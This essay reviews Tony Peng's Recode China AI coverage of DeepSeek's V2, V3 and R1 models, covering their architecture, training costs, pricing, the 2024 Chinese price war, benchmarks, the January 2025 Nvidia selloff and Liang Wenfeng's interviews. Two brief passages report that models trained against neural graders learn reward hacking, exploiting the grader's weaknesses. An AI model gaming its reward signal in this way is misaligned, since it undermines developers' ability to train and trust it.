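# Tony Peng's coverage of DeepSeek, from V2 to R1

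## The newsletter, the company and the cheap V2 model of 2024

DeepSeek is a company in Hangzhou, China, that develops large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most people outside China first heard of it in January 2025, when the success of its R1 model set off a steep fall in American technology shares. It already had a reputation inside the Chinese industry. In May 2024 it had released a model, DeepSeek-V2, at a price so low that China's largest internet companies cut their own within weeks. Tony Peng writes about DeepSeek and its competitors for English-speaking readers in a newsletter, Recode China AI.

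In his short biography in Reletter's *Recode China AI*, an entry in a directory of newsletters, Peng introduces himself as a former AI reporter and the former global head of communications at Baidu, the Chinese search company. Baidu builds language models under the name ERNIE, competes directly with DeepSeek, and was one of the companies that cut prices in 2024. Peng therefore knows from experience how a large Chinese AI company presents itself, but his former job also gives readers a reason to check what he writes about Baidu and its competitors against other sources.

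Reletter lists the newsletter as a weekly and counted 187 issues by the spring of 2026, about three and a half years' worth at that rate. On the last day of 2024 Peng published a year-end list, *Top 10 China's AI Stories in 2024*. In the first half of 2025 he published technical analysis of new models, commentary on company strategy, and translations, including the first public interview with DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. By autumn 2026 he was also running a weekly news digest. Peng (2026) explains in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that an AI agent compiles and drafts most of the digest from news reports, and that he then checks the facts and edits the text. So a sentence in Recode China AI may be Peng's own argument, his translation of somebody else's, or a news summary he has approved.

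### DeepSeek and the terms of its trade

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund, which trades using mathematical models. Liang, who co-founded High-Flyer, set up DeepSeek in 2023. The fund owns the company and finances it with what ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* calls "no-strings-attached hedge fund money". It could also supply computing power. KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* put the fund's stock of Nvidia A100s, a standard chip for training AI models, at more than 10,000. Few start-ups begin with such backing, which let DeepSeek spend its first year on research without having to show investors revenue.

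Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often just part of a word. A thousand tokens of English are roughly 750 words. Developers who build products on a model usually pay to access it over the internet through an application programming interface (API). Companies quote the API price per million tokens, with one rate for the text the model reads (input) and generally a higher one for the text it writes (output).

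DeepSeek sold access to V2 in this way and also released its weights for free. Weights, or parameters, are the internal numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can download open weights, run the model and adapt it, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. V2 needed eight data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which is far beyond a home computer but well within a cloud company's reach. Other firms could therefore host V2 and sell access to it themselves, which limited what DeepSeek could charge.

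### Why V2 cost little to run

V2's low price comes from two design features of its transformer, the structure that nearly all language models share. A transformer processes text in layers, and each layer has two main parts. The attention part relates each token to the tokens before it. The feed-forward part processes each token separately and contains most of the parameters.

An ordinary, "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits its feed-forward part into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token only to the experts it scores highest for that token. *DeepSeek's Next Move* (Recode China AI, 2026) reports that V2 has 160 specialised experts per layer and picks 6 of them for each token, while 2 further experts process every token. The model uses only 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters, about 9%, on a given token.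 DeepSeek's previous large model was dense and had 67 billion parameters, so V2 was three and a half times as large but used less than a third as many parameters per token. The whole model still has to fit in memory, so the design reduces computation but not storage. DeepSeek has since taken the idea much further with V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters and uses as few as 8 to 16 billion at a time, as Peng (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation*.

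DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-V2: A Strong, Economical, and Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Language Model* (2024), reports that training the older model on a trillion tokens took 300,600 hours of chip time, while training V2 took 172,800 hours, or 42.5% less. The saving is smaller than the drop in active parameters would suggest, partly because the experts sit on different chips and moving tokens between them takes time.

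The other feature, multi-head latent attention, deals with memory. When a model writes a reply, it keeps a record of every earlier token so that it does not have to reprocess them all for each new one. This record, the key-value cache, grows with the length of the text, and a server needs a separate one for each user. These caches soon take up much of a chip's memory and limit how many people the chip can serve at once.

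Standard attention stores in its cache two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each of the model's attention "heads". V2 has 128 heads, and each key or value has 128 numbers, so standard attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. Latent attention stores one compressed list of 576 numbers, from which the model recovers what it needs. DeepSeek's headline figure of a 93.3% smaller cache compares V2 with the company's 67-billion-parameter model, which already had a smaller cache than standard attention would need. The figure also includes the savings from rounding each stored number to about 6 bits.

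A smaller cache leaves room for more users on the same machine. On a server with eight Nvidia H800 chips, DeepSeek's researchers measured more than 50,000 output tokens per second, 5.76 times the older model's maximum. The company was testing its own product against its own earlier one, and the results do not show how V2 compared with the systems OpenAI or Google ran at the time. But DeepSeek had published the weights and described the method, so outsiders could test both.

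Peng wrote his account of V2 in early 2026, almost two years after the model's release. He describes V2 as part of DeepSeek's longer history with sparsity, which means using only a small part of a model, or of a text, at each step. In his view, sparsity was the simplest way for DeepSeek to make its models more capable while it was short of chips, computing power and memory bandwidth, and it has guided every design since the company's first mixture-of-experts model.

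This describes V2's experts well but its attention less well. Latent attention shrinks the record of each earlier token, but the model still uses all of them. DeepSeek's sparse attention methods came in 2025, according to Peng's own chronology. He also writes that the computing needed for attention grows "exponentially" as texts get longer. In standard attention it grows with the square of the length, so a text twice as long takes four times the work. This is much slower than exponential growth.

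V2's low price drew notice partly because the model was good. A week after its release, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, called it "a surprisingly powerful language model" in his newsletter, *Import AI 372* (Clark, 2024). He noted that it beat the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on a few hard tests. V2 led only narrowly in mathematics, 43.6% to 42.2%, but Llama 3 is a dense model and used more than three times as many parameters per token. Clark expected "Made in China" to become a familiar label on AI models, as it had on electric cars and drones.

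### What V2 cost its users

DeepSeek charged 1 yuan (about $0.14) per million input tokens and 2 yuan (about $0.28) per million output tokens. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 and $30. On 13 May 2024, a week after V2 came out, OpenAI launched GPT-4o at half GPT-4 Turbo's prices.

Suppose a company wants summaries of 10,000 documents. Each document is 10,000 tokens long, or about 7,500 words, and each summary is 2,000 tokens. The model has to read 100 million tokens and write 20 million.

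| Model (May 2024) | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | $0.14 | $0.28 | $19.60 |
| GPT-4o | $5 | $15 | $800 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $10 | $30 | $1,600 |

The job costs about 80 times as much on GPT-4 Turbo as on V2, and about 40 times as much on GPT-4o. For input alone, GPT-4 Turbo costs about 70 times as much, the ratio that the Chinese journalist Lily Yu gave in July 2024 when she introduced an interview with Liang. These comparisons make V2 look better than it was, since OpenAI's models were stronger and their prices included whatever profit the company could get. Yu's other comparison is a better measure of the engineering. V2 cost about a seventh as much as Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model of similar quality.

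Liang told Yu that DeepSeek was not selling below cost to win customers. He said the company had worked out what V2 cost to run and added a modest profit, and that he had not expected anyone to be so sensitive about price. He said the price was low because DeepSeek's costs had fallen as a by-product of its research into new model designs, and because he thought AI should be affordable for everyone. A brand of the technology outlet 36Kr published the interview in Chinese, and ChinaTalk published an English translation that November.

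Liang had an obvious interest in saying so, but the numbers in the V2 paper make it believable. A server that generates 50,000 tokens per second produces 180 million in an hour, which would bring in 360 yuan, or about $50, at 2 yuan per million. If each of the eight chips rents for $2 an hour, a plausible rate, the server costs $16 an hour. No service runs at full speed around the clock, and this rough estimate leaves out salaries and the cost of training the model. Still, DeepSeek could have roughly covered the cost of the chips by keeping its servers busy only a third of the time.

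### The price war

DeepSeek released V2 on 6 May 2024 and had the lowest price among major developers for little more than a week. On 15 May ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, priced its Doubao model at 0.8 yuan per million tokens. ByteDance said this was 99% below the industry average, as Lim (2024) reported in *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up*. On 21 May Alibaba cut the price of its Qwen-Long model from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan per million input tokens. Baidu responded within four hours, according to KrASIA, by making its ERNIE Speed and ERNIE Lite models free.

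Accounts from those weeks disagree on ByteDance's price. *Igniting a price war in the Chinese large-scale model market* (Zhao, 2024) gives 0.6 yuan per million tokens, while Lim and KrASIA both give 0.8. The higher figure is also consistent with ByteDance's claim, reported by TechNode (2024), that one yuan would pay for 2 million Chinese characters. At 0.8 yuan per million tokens, one yuan buys 1.25 million tokens, and a token often covers more than one character.

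KrASIA and Zhao both name V2 as the trigger, and the order of events and the size of the cuts support them. Prices had been falling in 2023 too, but gradually, as companies learned to train and run their models more efficiently. In November of that year, for example, Baidu changed how it counted tokens, which lowered its prices by about 20%. A cut of 97% in a day was far outside that trend. But V2 can hardly have been the only cause. Lim describes rock-bottom pricing as a habit of China's biggest companies when they face competition, and competition was heavy. Chinese developers had released more than 200 large language models since October 2023, according to a June report from TechNode (2024). DeepSeek, a small company with few customers to lose, had shown that a good model could sell for 1 yuan, which made it hard for a larger company to justify charging 20.

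The headline discounts also covered less than they seemed to. Baidu's free models were two of its lighter ones, as Le points out in *Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance heat up price war in China's AI market*. In early June, the start-up Zhipu announced its second price cut in a month, and its chief executive, Zhang Peng, denied that this was "a simple price war". Even after the cut, Zhipu's most advanced model cost 1 yuan per 10,000 input tokens, or 100 yuan per million, a hundred times the price of V2.

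Liang drew the same distinction in his interview with Yu. He said Zhipu had cut prices first, but only on an entry-level product, and ByteDance was the first to match DeepSeek with a flagship model. He believed that the large companies had much higher running costs than DeepSeek and were now selling at a loss, much as Chinese internet firms had once subsidized their services to gain users. This was an informed guess, since he could not see his competitors' accounts. Alibaba and Baidu had a motive to accept losses because they also sell cloud computing, and businesses drawn in by a cheap model may go on to pay for storage and servers. Start-ups that sell only their models have no such second income, and Le reported at the time that the cuts were putting them under pressure. High-Flyer's funding protected DeepSeek from the worst of that pressure.

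The price cuts continued through the year. In December 2024 ByteDance cut the price of a model that interprets images by 85%, and The Star's *TikTok parent ByteDance intensifies China AI rivalry with 85% price cut* (2024) still described "a brutal price war". DeepSeek later charged several times V2's price for stronger models such as R1. Its cheaper April 2026 model, V4-Flash, costs $0.28 per million output tokens, almost exactly V2's launch price. Fortune (2026) contrasted that price with the rising prices of OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese developers.

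## V3, R1 and the claims of efficiency, December 2024 to January 2025

DeepSeek released V2's successor, V3, in late December 2024 and a reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. V2 had drawn attention for its price to users, but with V3 the focus shifted to DeepSeek's own spending, because the company put the training cost at about $5.6 million. That figure, which comes from a simple calculation, covers much less than the full cost of developing the model.

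### How DeepSeek arrived at $5.6 million

V3 keeps V2's mixture-of-experts design and latent attention but is much larger. It has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them, or 5.5%, for each token. DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export controls. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates the training cost by multiplying the total hours the chips ran by an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour.

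Each trillion tokens of training text took 180,000 chip hours, so the full 14.8 trillion took 2.664 million. DeepSeek then used 119,000 chip hours to extend the length of text V3 can handle and 5,000 for post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
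| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The reported 2.664 million chip-hours are believable. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3. Each chip would therefore have averaged about 340 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of an H800's peak speed in the usual 16-bit format, which is normal for a well-run training job. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own formulas and gets a similar figure, about 2.5 million hours. It estimates the cost at only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper computing.

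DeepSeek ran the job on its own cluster of 2,048 chips, so the $2 is an assumed rent that nobody paid. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also states that the dollar total excludes earlier research and "ablation experiments", which test the effect of changing one part of a design. The $10,000 for post-training looks incomplete too, because V3 learned at that stage from the outputs of a model in the R1 series, and that model must have cost far more than $10,000 to train.

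Critics added staff and hardware to the cost of V3. DeepSeek reportedly had 100 to 150 engineers, according to Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*. At an average of $100,000 each per year, which is probably too low, a year of their work would cost two or three times as much as the V3 training run. Buying 2,048 chips at, say, $30,000 each would cost another $61 million, not including servers, networking and electricity.

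The largest estimates covered the whole company. Synthesis AI reported that in January 2025 SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated DeepSeek's total capital spending at about $1.6 billion. Its founder, Dylan Patel, had guessed that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H800. The Low Down's *Why big techs didnt use the DeepSeek approach* disputed that number and put the stock at about 10,000 older A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s. Even that smaller stock probably cost well over $100 million.

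A team that already had DeepSeek's design, data, software and chips could still have repeated the final training run for about $5.6 million, so the figure is not false. Developing V3 from scratch would have cost more, and DeepSeek did not claim otherwise.

### How Peng read V3

Peng (2025) covered the model in *Inside DeepSeek-V3* in the first days of January and apologised for not doing so sooner. He reported the 2.788 million chip hours and a cost of "under $6 million", but did not mention what that cost excluded. A reader could easily have concluded that DeepSeek had developed V3 for $6 million.

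His main comparison was with Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model, which took 30.84 million chip hours, about 11 times as many as V3. This is a fairer test than the dollar figure because both numbers count computing for training and exclude salaries and buildings. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model and uses 10.9 times as many parameters per token as V3, while the two companies trained on similar amounts of text. The difference in active parameters therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference in chip hours, and DeepSeek's chips did not do much more work per hour than Meta's.

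Peng put sparsity first among his reasons for V3's low cost, which fits this arithmetic. He described the 37 billion parameters as the number active "during inference", when the model is answering users. Only 37 billion are active during training too, which is why training was also cheap.

He also listed two techniques that V2 had lacked. One is to do much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which saves memory and in theory doubles the speed. The other keeps the experts evenly busy. If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, the chips holding them fall behind while other chips wait. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds an adjustable number to each expert's score, lowering the number when the expert gets too many tokens and raising it when it gets too few. The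 adjustment changes which experts the router picks but not how much each one contributes to the result.

Peng argued that export controls had forced Chinese laboratories to find such savings. He noted that the H800 exchanges data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. However, he did not list the engineering that best supports his argument. DeepSeek's engineers had each chip send tokens from one batch to experts on other chips while it computed on another batch, which hid most of the delay from slow connections.

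To show how fast DeepSeek was improving, Peng cited a researcher's estimate that it had made 60% better use of its H800s within six months. The measure is active parameters (in billions) times training tokens (in trillions), divided by millions of chip hours. V3 scores 196 and V2 scores 121, but the calculation includes all of V3's training hours and only V2's pre-training hours. With pre-training alone for both models, V3 scores about 206 and the improvement is closer to 70%.

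The issue is less consistent about money. Peng used the phrase "tight budget" in a heading, yet he also reported that High-Flyer managed about $8 billion, that DeepSeek had a cluster of 10,000 A100s, and that Liang saw chips, not money, as the constraint. These facts point to a well-funded laboratory with restricted access to hardware. Peng did not connect them to the $6 million figure, though doing so could have warned readers against taking it as the cost of the whole effort.

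He was more careful about what V3 meant for competition between China and the United States. He pointed out that cheaper training was not new, citing two older models, Hugging Face's DistilBERT and Google's GLaM. He added that the Chinese start-up 01.AI had reportedly spent only $3 million on a model close to GPT-4o. He quoted the commentator Kevin Xu, who thought export controls were largely working because V3 was "very good, but not frontier". Peng was not surprised that a Chinese company had matched GPT-4o. He expected China to keep pace with the United States, but did not think a Chinese laboratory would release a GPT-5-level model before OpenAI or Google.

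### R1-Zero and the comparison with AlphaZero

Two and a half weeks later DeepSeek released R1, its answer to a newer OpenAI model, o1. OpenAI had introduced o1 in September 2024 as a reasoning model, one that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, but did not publish its training method. On 23 January 2025, three days after R1's release, Peng published *DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5*, with a headline about how Chinese laboratories were "Closing the Gap with OpenAI's o1". The subtitle presented DeepSeek and a second start-up, Moonshot AI, as equals that had both built models that "rival OpenAI's o1" and shared what they had learned.

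DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) begins with an experimental model called R1-Zero. The researchers started from the version of V3 that had only been pre-trained and skipped the usual next step, in which a model imitates worked examples written by people. They went straight to reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a computer can check.

In each round the model wrote 16 answers to a question. A program compared the final answer with the known solution, or ran the code against a set of tests. The model also earned credit for placing its reasoning between the required markers. Training then made the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, according to this formula:

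advantage = (answer's score − average score of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 scores

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, with each correct answer scoring 1 and each wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. Comparing answers within a group also takes less computing than the standard method, which trains a second network to estimate the expected score. Limits on the size of each update keep the model from changing too abruptly.

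DeepSeek's researchers scored only the model's result and left it free to reach that result in any way. They did not have a neural network grade the reasoning because they had found that during long training a model learns to exploit such a grader's weaknesses, a problem known as reward hacking.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*. Accuracy reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. The answers also grew longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, without having been given examples of this. At one point it began using the word "wait" much more often when going back over a step.

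Peng compared R1-Zero in a 20 January post to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go in 2017 by playing against itself, knowing only the rules. The comparison holds for the training signal, because in both cases an automatic rule decided whether an attempt had succeeded, and the program found effective methods without copying human solutions.

But AlphaZero began with random parameters, while R1-Zero began with a model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including much human writing and some worked mathematics. That model could solve almost a sixth of the AIME problems before reinforcement learning started. AlphaZero also produced its own practice material, since every improvement gave it a stronger opponent. R1-Zero had a fixed set of questions with known answers and went through it about 1.6 times. AlphaZero also searched through moves before choosing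 one, whereas R1-Zero wrote out a single line of reasoning. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* observed that attempts to reproduce o1 were moving away from explicit search in general.

### Why R1 needed more than reinforcement learning

R1-Zero was a poor product. It mixed English and Chinese within a single answer, and its reasoning was hard to read. It was also weak at writing and general questions, because DeepSeek had trained it only on problems with checkable answers. For R1, DeepSeek therefore brought back some of what it had removed.

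The researchers first trained V3's base model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, which Interconnects describes as synthetic data from R1-Zero. They then applied reinforcement learning much as before, with an extra reward for staying in one language. This reward slightly lowered the model's scores, which DeepSeek accepted for the sake of readability. Next, the researchers had the model generate many answers, kept the good ones, and trained on them together with ordinary material such as writing tasks. According to Interconnects, about three quarters of this set was reasoning.

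A last round of reinforcement learning also covered helpfulness and safety. No simple program can check whether an essay is helpful, so here DeepSeek used neural networks as graders. It trained them on 66,000 pairs of answers for helpfulness and 106,000 labelled examples for safety. It used these preference rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. Automatic checking had worked very well for mathematics and code, but DeepSeek had no equally reliable signal for a chatbot's other tasks.

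DeepMind's AlphaGo started from human games, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which used none, beat it. Of DeepSeek's two models, R1, the one that started from examples, did better. It scored 79.8% on AIME, slightly higher than R1-Zero, and was much easier to use.

The R1 paper of January 2025 gave no training cost. The version that *Nature* published in September 2025 put it at $294,000, or 147,000 H800 hours at the same assumed $2 an hour. R1-Zero accounted for about 101,000 of those hours. The figure excludes the cost of training V3's base model, on which R1 was built. Adding the two gives about $5.9 million, still without the research, staff and hardware that the V3 figure left out. Once DeepSeek had a strong base model, it could add reasoning with about 5% more computing.

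### R1, Kimi k1.5 and the gap with o1

Moonshot AI, founded in Beijing in 2023, released Kimi k1.5 slightly more than an hour after R1, Yicai Global reported in *Chinese AI Firms Debut New LLMs to Rival OpenAI's Powerful O1*. Moonshot's researchers had independently developed a similar training method. According to a summary of *Kimi K1.5* (2025), they too trained the model to write long chains of reasoning, without tree search or rewards for individual steps. They treated the length of the chain as a computing budget that they could increase to get better answers.

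Unlike R1, k1.5 worked with images as well as text. Pandaily's *Kimi k1.5* describes a technique Moonshot called long2short, which used the long chains of reasoning to improve models that give short answers. Shorter reasoning costs users less, since they pay for every token. DeepSeek's advantage was that it published R1's weights under a licence that permits commercial use, along with R1-Zero and six smaller models trained on R1's outputs, while Moonshot kept k1.5's weights private.

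The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* claimed performance comparable to o1 on reasoning tasks. The table lists the paper's figures for R1 and o1 alongside Moonshot's figures for k1.5.

| Test | R1 | o1 | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 97.3% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, percentile) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 94 |
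| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% | – |

R1's 0.6-point lead on AIME means little, because the test has only 30 questions and 0.6 points is less than a fifth of one question. On science questions, o1 was clearly ahead. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* counted 5 wins for R1 in 11 tests against o1, which makes the two roughly equal. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because the model was hard to access from mainland China.

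Peng's headline therefore holds for o1, at least in mathematics and programming. OpenAI had already announced a stronger successor, o3, in December 2024, so the gap with the company had not necessarily closed, and Peng was accurate in naming the model rather than OpenAI. He was also right to treat R1 and k1.5 together. Two laboratories had reported nearly the same scores, using nearly the same method, on the same day, which made it less likely that R1 depended on a secret known only to DeepSeek.

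R1 and o1 differed far more in price than in scores. DeepSeek charged 16 yuan, or about $2.19, per million output tokens for R1, according to Pandaily's *Follow-Up On OpenAI, China's o1-Class Reasoning Models Are Being Introduced*. OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much, which Towards AI's *TAI #136* rounded up to 30. An answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning would cost about 2 cents on R1 and 60 cents on o1. The real ratio also depends on how many tokens each model uses. If R1 needed twice as many for the same problem, o1 would cost about 14 times as much.

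The price ratio also does not show that R1 was 27 times cheaper to run. OpenAI's price included a profit margin of unknown size, and DeepSeek's own prices did not follow computing costs exactly. R1 has the same number of parameters as V3, so a token takes about the same amount of arithmetic on either model, but DeepSeek charged twice as much for R1's output as the $1.10 Peng had listed for V3. Long chains of reasoning use more memory, which may explain part of the difference.

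Moonshot's K1.5 nearly matched R1's scores, but developers could not download it. Peng told The Wire China for *Who is Moonshot AI* (2025) that Moonshot had been "one of the hottest rockstars of 2024" but lost steam after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, and recovered only with a later model, K2.

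## The market fall and Liang Wenfeng's account of his company, late January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January 2025, and American investors took a week to react. That day Liang attended a symposium with China's premier, Li Qiang. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* describes state television pictures of him sitting among grey-haired academics, officials and the heads of state-owned companies. Two days later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that DeepSeek's new model was "super impressive", according to Fortune (2025).

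By 25 January, people had downloaded DeepSeek's free chatbot app 1.6 million times, and it ranked first in the iPhone app stores of six countries, including the United States, Britain and China, according to figures in Fortune (2025).

The selling began in Asia and Europe on Monday 27 January. Shares in the chip-equipment makers Advantest and ASML slumped, while those in the Chinese AI company Iflytek rose, according to Bloomberg's *China’s DeepSeek Tops iPhone Downloads and Spurs AI Selloff* (2025). In New York, the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 3%, according to Lim's *DeepSeek isn’t China’s only new AI model* (2025). Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value. VOI's *Jevons Paradox* calls this the largest one-day loss by any company in history and puts the fall at 17%. Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* gives 18%, but Nvidia was worth about $3.5 trillion the previous Friday,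 so 17% is closer. Nvidia's shares rose about 9% on Tuesday, recovering less than half the loss.

Most of the technical information was already public by then. DeepSeek had published V3's $5.6 million training cost a month earlier, and R1 had been out for four full trading days in New York. The app's sudden popularity was more recent, and it was probably how investors who did not read technical reports learned of the cost figure.

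### Would cheaper models need fewer chips?

Since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, investors had bet that better AI would require ever more advanced chips, most of them from Nvidia. DeepSeek appeared to have built a model as good as OpenAI's with far less computing. If American companies could do the same, they might cancel some of their orders, and Nvidia's future sales would be lower than investors had assumed when pricing its shares.

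This reasoning treats demand for AI as fixed. Fortune (2025) countered it on the day of the fall with the Jevons paradox, named after the British economist William Stanley Jevons. In 1865 he observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's total coal use, because they made steam power cheap enough for many new purposes.

The same can happen with computing, but chip demand rises only if token use grows by a larger factor than the cost per token falls. Total spending is the number of tokens people use multiplied by the cost of each token. If the cost falls to a tenth, spending halves if people use 5 times as many tokens and doubles if they use 20 times as many.

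Reasoning models made such growth more likely. A conventional chatbot might answer a hard question in 500 tokens, while R1 might write 10,000 tokens of reasoning first. A company that switched to R1 would need about 20 times as many tokens to serve the same customers. A laboratory that learned DeepSeek's methods could also keep all its chips and train a larger model on them.

Nadella was among those who invoked Jevons. In February, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said investors had got it wrong (Nolan, 2025, *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff*). Both men had an interest in the argument, since Microsoft rents out computing power and Nvidia sells the chips that provide it. But a year after the fall, Nvidia's shares had risen about 80% from their January 2025 low (Caixin Global, 2026, *Why ByteDance Matters More Than DeepSeek in the Global AI Race*).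 The recovery is strong evidence against the prediction that demand would shrink, though it does not prove that cheaper models caused the extra demand, because companies were buying chips for many other reasons too.

Peng seems to have written little about the market. No Recode China AI post published between 27 January and the end of February 2025 mentions share prices in its headline or subtitle. The subtitle of *China's ChatGPT Moment*, published on 27 February, is about the app's 100 million downloads and the pressure on Chinese technology companies.

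Peng came closer to addressing the investors' question in his 2026 Recode China AI essay on V4. He wrote that V3 and R1 had upended the beliefs that a leading model required spending hundreds of millions, that only Silicon Valley had the talent to train one, and that a shortage of chips was widening China's gap with the United States. The essay does not mention the fall in shares. Peng overstates the case against the first belief, because the $5.6 million covered only one training run.

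### Liang's first interview

On the day Nvidia's shares fell, Peng published *The Deep Roots of DeepSeek*, his translation of Liang's first public interview. Peng suggested that Liang's early views "may hold the secret" of the company's rise. CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster, also published translated extracts from Liang's interviews that day.

Waves, the 36Kr brand that would interview Liang again in 2024, had published the original interview on 23 May 2023. High-Flyer had named DeepSeek only that month, and the new company had not yet released a model. *The Madness of High-Flyer*, which appears under the name of the interviewer, Yu (2023), gives an English version by another translator, Cosmia Nebula.

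Yu asked why a quantitative fund would build large language models. Liang said the project had no direct connection with finance, so he had set up a separate company for it. Its aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He thought language models were probably a necessary step, because human thinking might be a process of putting language together. DeepSeek wanted to test that idea, and he described the motive as curiosity.

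Liang said that basic research earns a poor return, and he did not claim that the plan made commercial sense. The venture capital firms he had spoken to wanted products and a way to sell their stakes, so High-Flyer would pay instead. He also said that research costs more than copying. A company reproducing a known model can follow published papers and succeed in a few attempts, but a company looking for something new has to run many experiments and comparisons. DeepSeek's later cost figure for V3 excluded this kind of work.

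Liang said the fund had 100 graphics chips in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and later 10,000. According to Yu, the two largest purchases were a cluster called Firefly I, which cost about 200 million yuan and held 1,100 chips, and its successor, Firefly II, which cost 1 billion yuan and held about 10,000 A100s. Firefly II therefore cost about 100,000 yuan, or roughly $15,000, per chip, including the other equipment. According to a Chinese business publication Yu cites, no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 such chips.

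Liang denied that he had bought the chips for trading, which he said would have needed only a few. He compared the purchase to a family buying a piano, which makes sense if the family can afford it and has people eager to play. A business partner's recollection supports his claim that he had planned this for a long time. The partner told the *Financial Times*, as Fortune (2025) reported, that Liang had talked about building a 10,000-chip cluster when they first met, and added, "We didn't take him seriously."

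Liang said that High-Flyer hired for ability over experience and filled most of its core technical posts with people who had graduated within the past two years. He believed that experienced people tend to say at once how something should be done, while beginners keep trying approaches until they find one that suits the current problem. His examples included the fund's two main salespeople, one of whom had previously traded German machinery while the other had written software for a broker. They achieved nothing in their first year and began to get results in the second.

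Liang thought managers should give such people important work and then leave them alone. High-Flyer set no numerical performance targets and had no written statement of its culture, because he thought written rules would get in the way of new ideas. He expected employees to learn how to act from their managers' example.

Nearly all of this describes the hedge fund. DeepSeek had only just assembled its first team and was borrowing staff from High-Flyer, so the interview can show only how Liang intended to run the laboratory. He was also still recruiting, so when he told readers that he wanted curious young people and that experience hardly mattered, he was partly advertising jobs.

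### What Liang said after V2

Yu's second interview, from July 2024, is better evidence because DeepSeek had released V2 by then. Jack Clark of Anthropic had speculated that the people behind it were unusually brilliant, and Yu asked Liang who they were. "There are no wizards," Liang replied, as translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He said most were new graduates of leading universities, fourth- or fifth-year doctoral students, or people who had graduated a few years earlier. Nobody on the V2 team had returned to China from abroad.

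Liang said DeepSeek generally did not assign roles in advance. Researchers brought their own ideas, discussed them with whoever was interested, and could use the company's chips without asking for approval. Managers assigned more people and computing power once an idea looked promising.

According to Liang, V2's latent attention began when a young researcher studied how attention methods had developed and decided to design an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team, which needed months to make the idea work. An unnamed AI researcher told Yu that most companies would have dropped such a proposal at once for lack of confidence.

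This is the strongest example in either interview, because the result is public and other developers could test it. It also shows that DeepSeek was less loosely run than the first interview might suggest, since one person was free to start the project but the company committed a team for months to finish it.

Liang said Chinese companies had enough capital but lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people for original work. He estimated that Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much computing as the best foreign ones to get the same result. Weaker model designs and training methods doubled the amount they needed, and learning less from their data doubled it again.

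### What is known about the staff

Zegart and Johnston, of the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, checked part of Liang's account in 2025. They looked up the careers of the 223 people named on five DeepSeek papers in OpenAlex, a public database of academic publications. More than half of those they could trace had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of those had since gone back to China.

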